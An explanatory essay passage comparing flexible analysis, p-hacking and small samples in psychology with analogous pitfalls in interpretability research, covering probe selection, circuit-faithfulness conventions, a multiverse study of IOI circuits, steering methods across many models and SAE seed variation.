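When there is no effect, a single test has a 5% chance of a false positive and a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If a researcher runs k independent tests, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

When there is no real effect and each test uses a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five independent tests and 64% for twenty. It passes 50% at 14 tests.

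The psychologist's 24 analyses are not independent, because they all use the same 80 people and mostly the same words. If one gives a low p-value, the others probably will too. The formula gives 71% for 24 independent tests, but her true figure would be much lower. To find out how much lower, one has to simulate realistic cases.

Simmons and colleagues used random numbers to simulate 15,000 experiments with 20 people per condition and no real difference between conditions. They counted how often at least one analysis gave a p-value below 0.05.

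| What the researcher does | False positives |
|---|---|
| Runs one analysis, fixed in advance | 5% |
| Measures two related outcomes and tests each one and their average | 9.5% |
| Tests after 20 people per condition and, if the result is not significant, adds 10 more and tests again | 7.7% |
| Tests with and without taking gender into account | 11.7% |
| Runs three conditions and compares all of them or any two | 12.6% |
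| Combines the two outcomes with the extra participants | 14.4% |
| Also takes gender into account | 30.9% |
| Does all of these | 60.7% |

Three independent tests would give a false-positive rate of 14%, but the rate in the second row is only 9.5% because the two outcomes are correlated and the third test uses their average. If each practice added its own separate chance of a false positive, all four together would give about 36%. The rate in the last row is higher because a researcher can try each outcome with each treatment of gender and each pair of conditions, which multiplies the number of analyses. A stricter threshold of 0.01 lowers the combined rate, but only to 21.5%.

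Adding participants looks like the mildest practice in the table partly because the simulated researcher does it only once. If she starts with 10 people per condition and tests again after each additional one, up to 50, the false-positive rate is 22%. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a study with 100 such checks and got 37.6%. The rate was 2.2% with a method designed for repeated checking, so the excess false positives come from using an ordinary p-value, which isn't designed for that.

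Statisticians can correct a p-value for the number of tests. Simmons and colleagues rejected this correction as a general solution because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given result. A rule for counting them would also give researchers another choice to make.

### Why a single test can be as bad as many

Forking paths also inflate false positives, though this is less obvious because the researcher runs only one significance test. Suppose the psychologist gives everyone two unrelated memory tests, and noise affects neither score. If she checks both for significance and reports the better result, she will have a false positive in 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% of such experiments. Now suppose she graphs the averages first, then runs and reports a significance test only for the memory test with the larger gap. If the scores vary equally on both, the larger gap will almost always have the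 lower p-value, so her false-positive rate is again about 10%.

In Gelman and Loken's notation, y stands for the data, φ for the analyst's choices, and T(y; φ) for the resulting test. The 5% rate holds if the analyst settles φ before seeing y. With forking paths, the choices depend on the data, so the test is T(y; φ(y)). In p-hacking, the analyst computes T for many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think most psychologists follow forking paths rather than p-hack. When these psychologists are criticized, they hear an accusation of p-hacking, which they can truthfully deny.

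Gelman and Loken argue that researchers who use p-values can fairly be faulted for what they would have done with different data. Anyone who uses a p-value has already accepted this kind of reasoning, they say, because a p-value is a statement about what other data would have looked like. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, concludes from this that even a complete list of the analyses someone ran is not enough to tell whether a p-value is valid.

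Bem is a good test of this argument because he defended himself on this point. In his curtain experiment, participants guessed the position of erotic pictures better than chance but not that of other pictures. Bem and two colleagues replied to critics that he had predicted an effect for erotic pictures in advance, based on earlier studies. Gelman and Loken believe him but argue that his hypothesis was still loose enough to fit many results. If participants had done worse than chance with erotic pictures, he could have said that arousal interfered with their precognition. If men had done better with erotic pictures and women with romantic ones, that would also have fitted his hypothesis.

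In another of their examples, Petersen and colleagues (2013) reported that men's upper-body strength was linked to their views on redistributing wealth, and that the link depended on their socioeconomic status. The result for Americans was not significant with the questionnaire used in Denmark. The researchers noticed that two of its questions worked poorly in the United States, and the result became significant after they removed them. They disclosed this in their supplementary material and gave a sensible reason. But they probably wouldn't have looked as closely at those questions if the full questionnaire had given a significant result.

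Gelman and Loken add that flexibility matters much less when real effects are large, samples are large and measurements are precise. Much of psychology has none of these advantages, while interpretability research often has at least large samples.

### A song that made people younger

Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment to show what the rules of the time allowed. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After adjusting for father's age, the researchers found that those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger on average (20.1 versus 21.5 years, p = 0.040).

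Everything in this report was true, even though a song cannot change anyone's date of birth. But the report left out details that make the result less convincing. The full study had 34 students, including a third group who had listened to a children's song. The researchers had checked for significance after about every ten participants, without deciding in advance when to stop. They had also asked ten other questions, including the square root of 100 and how often the students referred to the past as "the good old days". Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference shrank to 0.9 years and the p-value rose to 0.33.

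A reviewer who saw only the short version would have had no reason to object. Adjusting for a parent's age even sounds careful, since older participants tend to have older parents.

The article became a classic, but not everyone who cited it understood it. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quoted a paper in a prominent journal that cited the article as a reason to avoid large samples, which supposedly produce false positives. A large sample does not make false positives more likely if the researcher fixes its size in advance.

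### How often psychologists did this

The simulations show what these practices can do but not how common they were. In a survey published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked psychologists at major American universities whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable practices, and 2,155 responded. To encourage honesty, they told some respondents that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful a scoring algorithm judged their answers to be. In this group, 67% admitted to leaving some of a study's measures out of a paper, 58% to deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance, 50% to reporting only studies that "worked", 35% to HARKing and 1.7% to falsifying data. Most of those who admitted to a practice thought it was at least possibly defensible.

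Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, objected to the wording. A careful researcher who runs many side analyses cannot fit them all into a paper, so she has to admit to "failing to report" measures even if they had no bearing on her finding. Likewise, nearly every experimenter has run a failed pilot study that no journal would print.

They also pointed out that asking whether people have ever done something doesn't measure how often they do it. Nearly everyone has been inside a church, but you can't infer from this how many people attend on a given Sunday. They therefore asked 1,138 German psychologists whether they had ever used each practice and, if so, for what share of their published findings. They also made most of the questions more specific. While 47% had at some point claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, they had done so for only about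 10% of all findings. Similarly, 22% had rounded down a p-value to get below the threshold, but for only 3.9% of all findings.

The share of findings matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the literature, so the lower numbers are the better guide. They may be too low, though, because they depend on people remembering and admitting what they did. Neither survey can capture forking paths well, because a psychologist who ran one analysis and never noticed that the data had shaped it would honestly answer no to most of the questions.

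### The same data in other hands

Researchers can also measure flexibility without relying on self-reports by running a many-analyst study, in which several analysts work independently on the same data. Few early studies of this kind allow a direct comparison of results. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, a review of such work in the social sciences, found only three papers that reported comparable effect sizes for each analyst, covering five hypotheses in total.

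Balazs Aczel and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, the robustness study from the SCORE programme. At least five analysts reanalysed each of 100 claims from a stratified random sample of studies published between 2009 and 2018. Other researchers checked whether the reanalyses were statistically appropriate.

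Only 34% of the reanalyses produced an effect size, measured as Cohen's d, within 0.05 of the original. In the café experiment, where d was 0.5, this would mean a result between 0.45 and 0.55. When the tolerance was widened to 0.2, the share rose to 57%. More of the reanalyses, 74%, supported the original conclusion, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite.

All the analysts agreed with the original authors for about a third of the studies, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree for only 22% of studies. The difference suggests that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable analysis, while others depend heavily on who does it. Experienced analysts were as likely as others to reach a different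 result. Experiments were more robust than observational studies, which usually leave more choices open.

These reanalysts did not need a significant result to get published, so the spread among them is mostly honest disagreement about method. But the original studies reported larger effects overall, with a mean effect size of 0.73 against 0.49 in the reanalyses, and a median of 0.43 against 0.35. If choice of method were the only cause, we would expect the original estimates to be too low about as often as too high. Aczel and colleagues note that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both.

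An alternative that takes less work is a multiverse analysis, in which one team runs every combination of defensible choices and reports the spread of results. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* applies this method to an earlier finding that psychologists who were less willing to share their data had made more statistical errors in their papers. The researchers first reproduced the original results. In the multiverse, the finding held under most combinations, but part of it disappeared when they used a standard way of estimating uncertainty instead of a more specialized one. They then tried and failed to replicate the finding on new data, which suggests that a finding that holds under most combinations can still be wrong.

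### What plays the part of the p-value in interpretability

Interpretability researchers usually persuade readers with a high score, such as a probe's accuracy, a circuit's faithfulness or steering's success rate, rather than a p-value below 0.05. If they try many settings and report the best one, they gain the same kind of unearned advantage as a psychologist who tries many tests and reports the one that worked.

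Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations encode whether a sentence is sarcastic, and in fact they contain no information about this. She trains probes on each of 12 layers, with four metrics for deciding when to stop training and three ways of first ablating other information from the activations, for a total of 12 × 4 × 3 = 144 settings. She scores each probe on the same 100 test sentences, half of them sarcastic. The probes can only perform at chance, so each should get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5.

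If the 144 probes guessed independently, we would expect the best one to get about 63 right. A reader who sees only this probe would calculate a p-value of about 0.01 and conclude that the model represents sarcasm. But with 144 tries, the chance that at least one probe gets at least 63 right is about 58%.

In practice the probes would not be independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so probes trained on them tend to get the same sentences right and wrong. If the 144 settings behaved like ten independent ones, the best score would be about 58%. If all the probes were identical, picking the best one would not raise the score.

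The researcher can remove the advantage by testing the winning probe once on 100 new sentences. Luck with the old sentences does not carry over, so its expected score is 50%. She could also reduce the advantage by using more test sentences from the start. With 10,000, the best of 144 independent guessers would get only about 51.3%. Psychologists have long known both remedies but often could not afford them. For an interpretability researcher, new sentences usually cost little.

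HARKing is also a risk in interpretability research. Researchers often form a hypothesis by looking at what a network does, which is fine if they then test it on something new. Kissane and colleagues, for example, drew a guess about the word "and" from their SAE features and then tested it with patching. If they had stopped at the features and presented the guess as a prediction, readers would have had much less reason to believe it.

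### Choices that change what is measured

Noise caused the probe researcher's problem, so fresh data solves it. But many choices in interpretability affect the result even without noise. For example, ablating whole heads and ablating the connections between them are different interventions, so their results can differ no matter how many sentences a researcher uses.

Miller and colleagues listed six choices researchers make when testing a circuit: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what to replace the removed activations with, which word positions to intervene at, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

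They then varied some of these choices for Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. Its faithfulness score fell when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every word position instead of only those the circuit specifies. It rose when they averaged over more sentences. It was also higher for sentences where the repeated name comes first in the opening clause than for those where it comes second.

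Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's performance. But calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method to get their 87%. Miller and colleagues found that the second gives much higher scores. They also found that scores vary widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit with a good average can still behave quite unlike the model on many inputs.

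*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* uses another convention. When calculating faithfulness for one small model, the researchers automatically include the features of its first layer in the circuits. As they added more features to the circuit, the score slowly approached 100%, but it did not rise or fall steadily.

Some of these choices have a correct answer. For example, if researchers describe a circuit as a set of connections, they should test it by ablating connections. But Miller and colleagues show that there isn't always a correct method, using tiny networks compiled from a written program, so that their mechanism is known. One network calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x, and one of its connections carries only information about each character's position. Replacing this information with the connection's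 values from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, so the connection seems unnecessary. But replacing it with zeros destroys the information, so the connection seems essential.

In earlier work, three automatic methods for finding circuits failed to fully recover the circuit that was supposed to be correct. That work had defined the correct circuit by replacing activations with zeros, while the methods replaced them with activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly, so the apparent failure came from the mismatch in ablations.

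This makes flexible analysis a different problem in interpretability than in psychology. The psychologist's 24 analyses are all meant to measure the effect of noise on memory, so if noise has no effect, the analyses that find one are wrong. Two interpretability researchers who find different circuits may both be right about what they measured. They are mistaken if they both call their result "the IOI circuit" without stating the choice it depends on.

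### One task, 15,840 analyses

Miller and colleagues mostly varied one choice at a time. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, used Miller and colleagues' software library to run a multiverse analysis of the same task in the same model. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts with the same tool would describe the model in the same way. This matters because circuits might one day supply the descriptions of a system's general logic that the European Union's AI Act requires from developers of high-risk systems.

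The study covers seven choices: the objective for selecting connections, the kind of ablation, the altered sentences used for the ablation, the metric, the threshold for a good enough circuit, the version of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale recorded the plan publicly before the main run. One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold, and the other 8,279 did not.

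Mahale wrote a program that turns each circuit into a simple claim so that circuits can be compared as explanations. Each claim gives the dominant part of the network (early, middle or late layers) and a size class (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible claims. Two of the 7,561 analyses picked at random have a 73.2% chance of producing different claims. Even if all nine claims were equally common, the chance would be only 89%.

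The most common claim, with 41% of analyses, was that the behaviour depends on a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The runner-up, with 28%, was a small circuit mainly in the late layers. If one ignores size, 47.9% of the analyses point to early layers, 43.6% to late ones and 8.5% to the middle. The chance that two of them disagree is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

1 − (0.479² + 0.436² + 0.085²) ≈ 57%

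The contradiction may be less stark than it looks. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier heads detect the repeated name and later heads copy the other name to the output. A small circuit that keeps only a few strong connections could consist mostly of the later heads, while a larger one includes much more of the network. Both would then capture part of the same process. Consistent with this, comparing only circuits of equal size, and only by layer, removes much of the disagreement, though 27% of pairs still disagree.

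Randomly chosen circuits of the same size disagree more often, in 38% of pairs, so the analyses do pick up something real about the model. But these averages combine very different cases, as the disagreement rates for the full nine-way claims show:

| Connections in the circuit | Number of analyses | Disagreement between found circuits | Disagreement between random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
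| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Circuits with 5,000 or more connections always produced the same claim. They make up about 40% of the equal-size pairs and lower the average disagreement. Among the smaller circuits, disagreement about layers is about 45%. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections also always produce the same claim, because they touch every part of the network. That claim gives no information about the task, so agreement between analysts doesn't prove that they are right.

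The smallest circuits also barely performed the task. Accuracy rose with circuit size, from 51% to 95%, and guessing would score 50%. A third of the analyses ended with a circuit of just ten connections, and few researchers would publish one that performed so poorly. The 73% therefore probably overstates how much serious analysts would disagree. Circuits of 500 to 2,000 connections are harder to dismiss, and they disagreed about half the time.

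The circuits differ in behavior as well as in their parts. The typical pair shares only 4% of its connections, so Mahale tested whether the two circuits still do the same job by checking whether they get the same sentences right. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.015 overall and never above 0.05 at any circuit size. Low agreement is expected for the smallest circuits, since their answers are guesses.

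Mahale also calculated how much disagreement would remain if everyone made one of the choices in the same way. Agreeing on the metric would help most, but it would only reduce the rate of disagreement from 73% to 59%. Agreeing on the kind of ablation would reduce it to 70%, and using the same random sample of prompts would change it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In psychology, flexible analysis can mislead because of chance differences between samples, but here the sample hardly matters, so testing on more prompts of the same kind would not make the analysts agree.

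These numbers come from one author's study of one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second model but had not done so when the paper appeared. The rule that turns circuits into claims is Mahale's own, and a different rule would give different rates, though moving the boundaries between size classes only shifts the main result between 70% and 77%. The discarded 52% of analyses may matter more. One metric lost almost none of its analyses and another lost 78%, so a single metric supplies over half of the remaining results instead of the intended quarter. The safer conclusion is that, on the field's most studied task, reasonable settings of a standard tool can lead to opposite claims about where in the model the computation happens. Quoting 73% as the rate at which interpretability researchers disagree would be a mistake.

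### Having a choice and exploiting it

Mahale ran every combination and reported them all, so the study measures how much the answer varies with the analyst's choices, as Aczel and colleagues did in the social sciences. It does not measure selective reporting, where a researcher sees several answers and publishes the most attractive one. Psychologists have admitted to this in surveys, though the surveys are imperfect. There seems to be no such survey of interpretability researchers, so nobody knows how often they try several layers, metrics or ablations and mention only one.

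Requiring researchers to list the analyses they left out would help when they have selected their results, but a researcher who runs a tool once with its default settings has no omitted analyses to list. She may publish a claim about the early layers without learning that another reasonable setting would have led her to the late ones, and her readers will find out only if someone tries that setting.

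## Sample size: people, prompts and models

A psychologist who plans one analysis, runs it and reports whatever it shows avoids p-hacking and forking paths, but she can still mislead readers if she tests too few people. Suppose café noise lowers recall by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). With 40 people in each group, her power is about 60%. With 20, it drops to about 34%, so about two out of three experiments would miss the effect.

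Studies with small samples are more likely to miss real effects. Their statistically significant results are also less trustworthy, because they exaggerate real effects and include a larger share of false positives. Both problems occur even if the psychologist does nothing wrong.

### Why significant results from weak studies are too large

In any sample, chance pushes the measured effect above or below the true one. With 20 people in each group, the measured effect size (d) has to reach about 0.64 for p to fall below 0.05. If the true d is 0.5, a study that measures it exactly gets a nonsignificant result, and every significant result in the right direction overestimates the effect.

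| People per group | Power | Smallest significant d | Average d of significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 40 | 60% | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 80% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 94% | 0.28 | 0.52 |

*Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging*, a review of research on the developing brain, describes the same mechanism, in which a small study can detect a true effect only when it greatly overestimates that effect. Larger samples reduce chance variation, but slowly. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* (2024) points out that this variation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

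If journals mostly publish significant results, readers mostly see the exaggerated estimates. With 20 people per group, replications would then find effects about 40% smaller than the published ones, even if every published effect were real. The Open Science Collaboration found that effects in its replications were half the size of the originals. Small samples could explain much of that drop if the original studies had similarly low statistical power.

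### How many significant findings are true

Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true and 800 are false. If their studies have a power of 80%, they will get significant results for 160 of the true hypotheses and 40 (5%) of the false ones, so 80% of their 200 significant findings are true. If the power is only 20%, they will still get 40 false positives but only 40 true positives, so half of their significant findings are false.

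Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, turned this reasoning into a formula for the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of significant findings that are true. R is the odds that a tested hypothesis is true, here 200 to 800, or 0.25. For every false hypothesis that researchers test, they test R true ones, so they get power × R true positives for every 0.05 false ones:

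PPV = (power × R) / (power × R + 0.05)

With R = 0.25, the PPV is 0.2 / 0.25 = 80% when power is 0.8 and 0.05 / 0.10 = 50% when power is 0.2. For the café experiment with 20 people per group, it would be 63%.

So far, everyone has reported their results honestly. Ioannidis also included a bias term, u, which is the share of analyses that researchers report as findings although an unbiased analysis would not have produced one. Selective reporting and flexible analysis both add to u. If u is 0.2, researchers in the low-power field will report 32 of the 160 true hypotheses that they would otherwise have missed. But they will also report 152 of the 760 false hypotheses that they would otherwise have correctly found no support for. They now have 72 true findings and 192 false ones, for a PPV of 27%. The general formula is:

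PPV = (power × R + u × (1 − power) × R) / (power × R + u × (1 − power) × R + 0.05 + 0.95 × u)

| | Power of 0.8 | Power of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 80% | 50% |
| Bias of 0.2 | 47% | 27% |

In this example, adding the bias to a well-powered field lowers the PPV about as much as cutting its power from 0.8 to 0.2 would. Larger samples cannot undo this. Ioannidis (2007) noted in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* that as ordinary error rates approach zero, the PPV rises only to 1 − u / (R + u), which is 56% here.

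The formula is uncontroversial, but the claim in the title depends on values for R and u that Ioannidis assumed rather than measured. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people think, but objected that the argument was partly circular, because under the model no study, not even a meta-analysis, can provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis replied that his estimates ranged from 0.1% to 85% depending on the kind of research. He also argued that most findings outside large studies and randomized trials would probably be false even without bias.

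The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) explains. Few effects in psychology are exactly zero, and an effect too small for anyone to notice would count as true. The formula is therefore better for seeing how power, odds and bias combine than for estimating what share of a real literature is wrong.

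### How weak the studies were

Calculating a study's power requires knowing the size of the true effect, which is what the study was meant to find out. In *Power Failure* (2013), Button and colleagues took 49 neuroscience meta-analyses from 2011, covering 730 studies, and treated each meta-analysis's average effect as the true one. The median power was 21%. If one in five effects tested in neuroscience were real (R = 0.25), about half of the field's significant findings would be false.

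Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalysed the same data and argued that this median obscures large differences between studies. When they calculated power for each of the 730 studies separately, the median was similar, at 23%, but the studies fell into clusters, including one with very high power. Median power was 11% for studies linking single genes to a disorder, 32% for brain imaging and 50% for psychology.

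Some of the lowest power estimates also don't show that a study was too small. One meta-analysis found no link at all between a gene variant and multiple sclerosis. If there is no effect, a study of any size has a 5% chance of a significant result, so even a study with more than 3,000 people is counted as having 5% power. Excluding all meta-analyses without a significant overall effect raised the median power to 30%, though this may also exclude small but real effects.

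But if positive results are more likely to be published, the meta-analyses overestimate the true effects and therefore the power, which is why Nord and colleagues regard their numbers as upper limits. The 50% figure comes from a sample of neuroscience studies, many of which compared patients with healthy people, so it is not an estimate for psychology as a whole and is weak evidence about the typical experiment in social psychology.

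The genetic studies also show that a field can recover. Nord and colleagues write that without large genetic consortia, researchers might still believe single common variants contribute substantially to the risk of mental disorders. *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* (2017) notes that trust in a significant finding depends on power, the odds and bias. It adds that researchers can in principle easily raise power by testing more people.

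### Small samples or p-hacking

Vu and Faridani (2026) argue in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* that small samples explain failed replications better than p-hacking or selective publication does. They ask how likely a result with a given p-value is to be significant again, in the same direction, if someone repeats the study with the same number of people.

If the original p-value was exactly 0.05 and the measured effect was exactly right, a repeat would succeed about half the time, because its result would be equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold. But effects measured near the threshold tend to be too large, so the real chance is lower. Vu and Faridani estimated the distribution of true effects in several fields from published results, correcting for selective publication. For a p-value of 0.05, they estimate a 22% chance of success in psychology,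 25% in experimental economics, and 10% for social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. In psychology, the chance rises to 37% at p = 0.01. A psychology finding needs a p-value below 0.00005 to have an 80% chance, and only 7 of the 68 they examined had one.

A weak study will often miss a real effect the second time, so a failed repeat of this size is weak evidence against the original result. It does not follow that three-quarters of results with p = 0.05 are false. In experimental economics, Vu and Faridani estimate a 16% probability that the effect behind such a result is close to zero. This rises only to 21% after a failed repeat, but falls to 2% after a successful one.

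Vu and Faridani give several reasons for playing down p-hacking. Their model leaves it out, yet it predicted the outcomes of 70 actual replications slightly better than markets in which researchers bet on them. Selective publication cannot explain the low chance of successful replication at a given p-value either. Journals that select results only by p-value change how many results with p = 0.05 readers see, but not the size of the effects behind them. Finally, across seven groups of studies, the chance of success at p = 0.05 rose steadily with the typical sample size. In economics, it was 34% for randomized trials but 43% to 50% for studies of observational data, which use much larger samples, even though some of these observational studies show more signs of p-hacking than the trials do.

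The successful predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. The model estimates true effects from published p-values, but a p-hacked result with no effect behind it looks just like a lucky result from a weak study. Both tend to have p-values a little below 0.05 and to fail when repeated. If p-hacking had produced many of the published results, the model would still have correctly predicted that they would not replicate, but by wrongly attributing them to small true effects. Its predictions for psychology also had an average squared error of 0.243, compared with 0.25 for giving every study a 50% chance of replicating.

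Vu and Faridani consider one kind of p-hacking, in which a researcher reports a p-value of 0.06 as 0.049. They correctly point out that this hardly matters, because results with either p-value are about equally likely to replicate. But Simmons and colleagues showed that four ordinary practices can produce a significant result in 61% of experiments where there is no effect. An exact repeat of such an experiment, without those practices, would have only a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the same direction.

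The comparison between fields rests on only seven data points, and the fields differ in much more than sample size. Nobody repeated the observational studies. Their estimated chance of replicating is for a hypothetical new sample analysed in exactly the same way, so a flaw in the method would carry over to the repeat.

The paper makes a good case that honest but small studies would be enough to produce low replication rates, but it does not establish that p-hacking contributed little. Small samples and p-hacking also make each other worse. With 20 people per group, a result needs a d of at least 0.64 to be significant, so any false positive looks like a large effect. With 1,000 people per group, a d of 0.09 is enough. P-hacking can still produce a significant result at that size, but readers can see that the supposed effect is tiny.

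### What more prompts can buy

The prompts that interpretability researchers run through a model are the most obvious counterpart to a psychologist's participants. Wang and colleagues' 100,000 sentences would be an enormous sample in psychology. If a measurement has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, its average has a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of 0.1 with 100 prompts and 0.01 with 10,000.

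Because prompts are easy to add, researchers can also reduce a problem that Ioannidis illustrated with genetics. Suppose researchers test 100,000 gene variants, of which ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. R is then about 0.0001, and with a power of 60% and the usual threshold of 0.05, only about one in 800 significant findings is true. Researchers who search tens of thousands of SAE features for a few that matter face similar odds, but with enough prompts they can use a much stricter threshold without losing power. In the genetics example, a threshold of 0.00001 with the same power would mean that 86% of the significant findings were true.

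With so many prompts, however, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. If a researcher compares two sets of 10,000 prompts each, a d of 0.03 is significant, though hardly anyone would care about an effect that small. Nord and colleagues give the same warning about very large studies in neuroscience. An interpretability paper should therefore report effect sizes as well as significance.

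A large number of prompts can also make a sample look more varied than it is. All of Wang and colleagues' sentences come from 15 templates, so adding more sentences from those templates would not show how the model handles other kinds of sentences.

### Models as the sample

Even perfect measurements of one model can poorly represent language models in general. A claim about all of them also depends on which models the researcher picked, just as a claim about human memory depends on which people the psychologist tested. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* makes the same distinction for brain research, where a result may hold up in new people with a similar background but fail in another age group or country.

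Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a certain ablation changes models' behaviour on average. She tests M models with N new prompts each and takes the average. If the models are a random sample, the standard error is the square root of:

(between-model variance) / M + (between-prompt variance) / (M × N)

The first part reflects the luck of which models she picked, and more prompts do nothing to reduce it. If the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across models, and single measurements have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, she gets:

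| Models | Prompts per model | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.06 |

With one model and 10,000 prompts, the standard error is √(0.04 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.20. With ten models and 100 prompts each, it is √(0.004 + 0.001) ≈ 0.07. The second design is almost three times as precise, with a tenth as many prompts in total.

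A researcher with only one model is also unlikely to notice the problem, because she can't see how much models differ and can only calculate a standard error from her prompts. With 10,000 prompts, that standard error is 0.01, which is correct for her model but twenty times too small for a claim about models in general.

In practice, nobody can draw a random sample of language models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* points out that the available models reflect what companies and researchers wanted to build. Ten models from one family also share much of their design and training data, so they provide less information than ten independent models. The real uncertainty is therefore often larger than the formula gives.

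### Steering methods on up to 36 models

Testing only a few models matters more if models differ a lot. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each method's inventors had tried it on only a few models.

One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make models more truthful. It compares the next-word probabilities at a model's last layer with those at an earlier one and favours words that have become more likely in between, on the theory that factual knowledge comes in at the later layers. DoLa's inventors had reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that DoLa helped Llama 7B, raising its accuracy from 26% to 32%.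 Of the nine other models they tried, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse. The largest drop, from 44% to 39%, was in Qwen 2 72B. Even with the best settings for each model, the average change across all ten was almost exactly zero.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, try to capture a task in a single vector. If a model sees five pairs of words and their opposites, it will usually give the opposite of a sixth word. Researchers take a vector from the model's activations while it processes such examples and insert it when the model sees a new word without any examples. If the vector captures the task, the model should do about as well as it did with the examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried this on 11 tasks, including translation and naming capital cities, and counted how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the accuracy with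 five examples:

| Share of accuracy recovered | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, best settings | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| All of it | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The function vector experiments used only 50 test words per task because the aim was to find large differences. This makes each accuracy uncertain by up to about 7 percentage points, but when models vary this much, it makes sense to test more models with fewer words each. Choosing the settings that scored best also favors lucky scores, so the middle column probably makes function vectors look somewhat better than they are.

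Researchers need to sample tasks too. In many models, function vectors worked poorly for translating from English but better for translating into it. The theory behind function vectors is that a few attention heads carry the information about a task. In one Mistral model, the vector for naming capitals began to work only when it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. A researcher who had studied only tasks that need few heads would have found good support for the theory.

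Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. But Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern in the number of layers, vocabulary size or other aspects of design that explained the failures. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a method will work on a new model without testing it on that model.

Results can be much more consistent when models have more in common. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability* examined attention heads that look back at the previous word or word fragment, in nine versions of each of four sizes of Pythia model. Versions of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting point and other chance events in training. The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and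 0.95 between versions of different sizes. But in the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 in some versions and in layer 4 in others. Nine versions of one model are therefore more than enough to learn when such heads form, but anyone who studied only one version could easily be wrong about where they form.

### The same model with a different SAE

Researchers who study only one model may still need more than one SAE, because an SAE is a network whose training starts from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small Pythia model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They matched the features of the two SAEs as well as possible and counted a feature as shared if it pointed in nearly the same direction as its match. Only 42% of features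 were shared, and for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B the figure was 30%.

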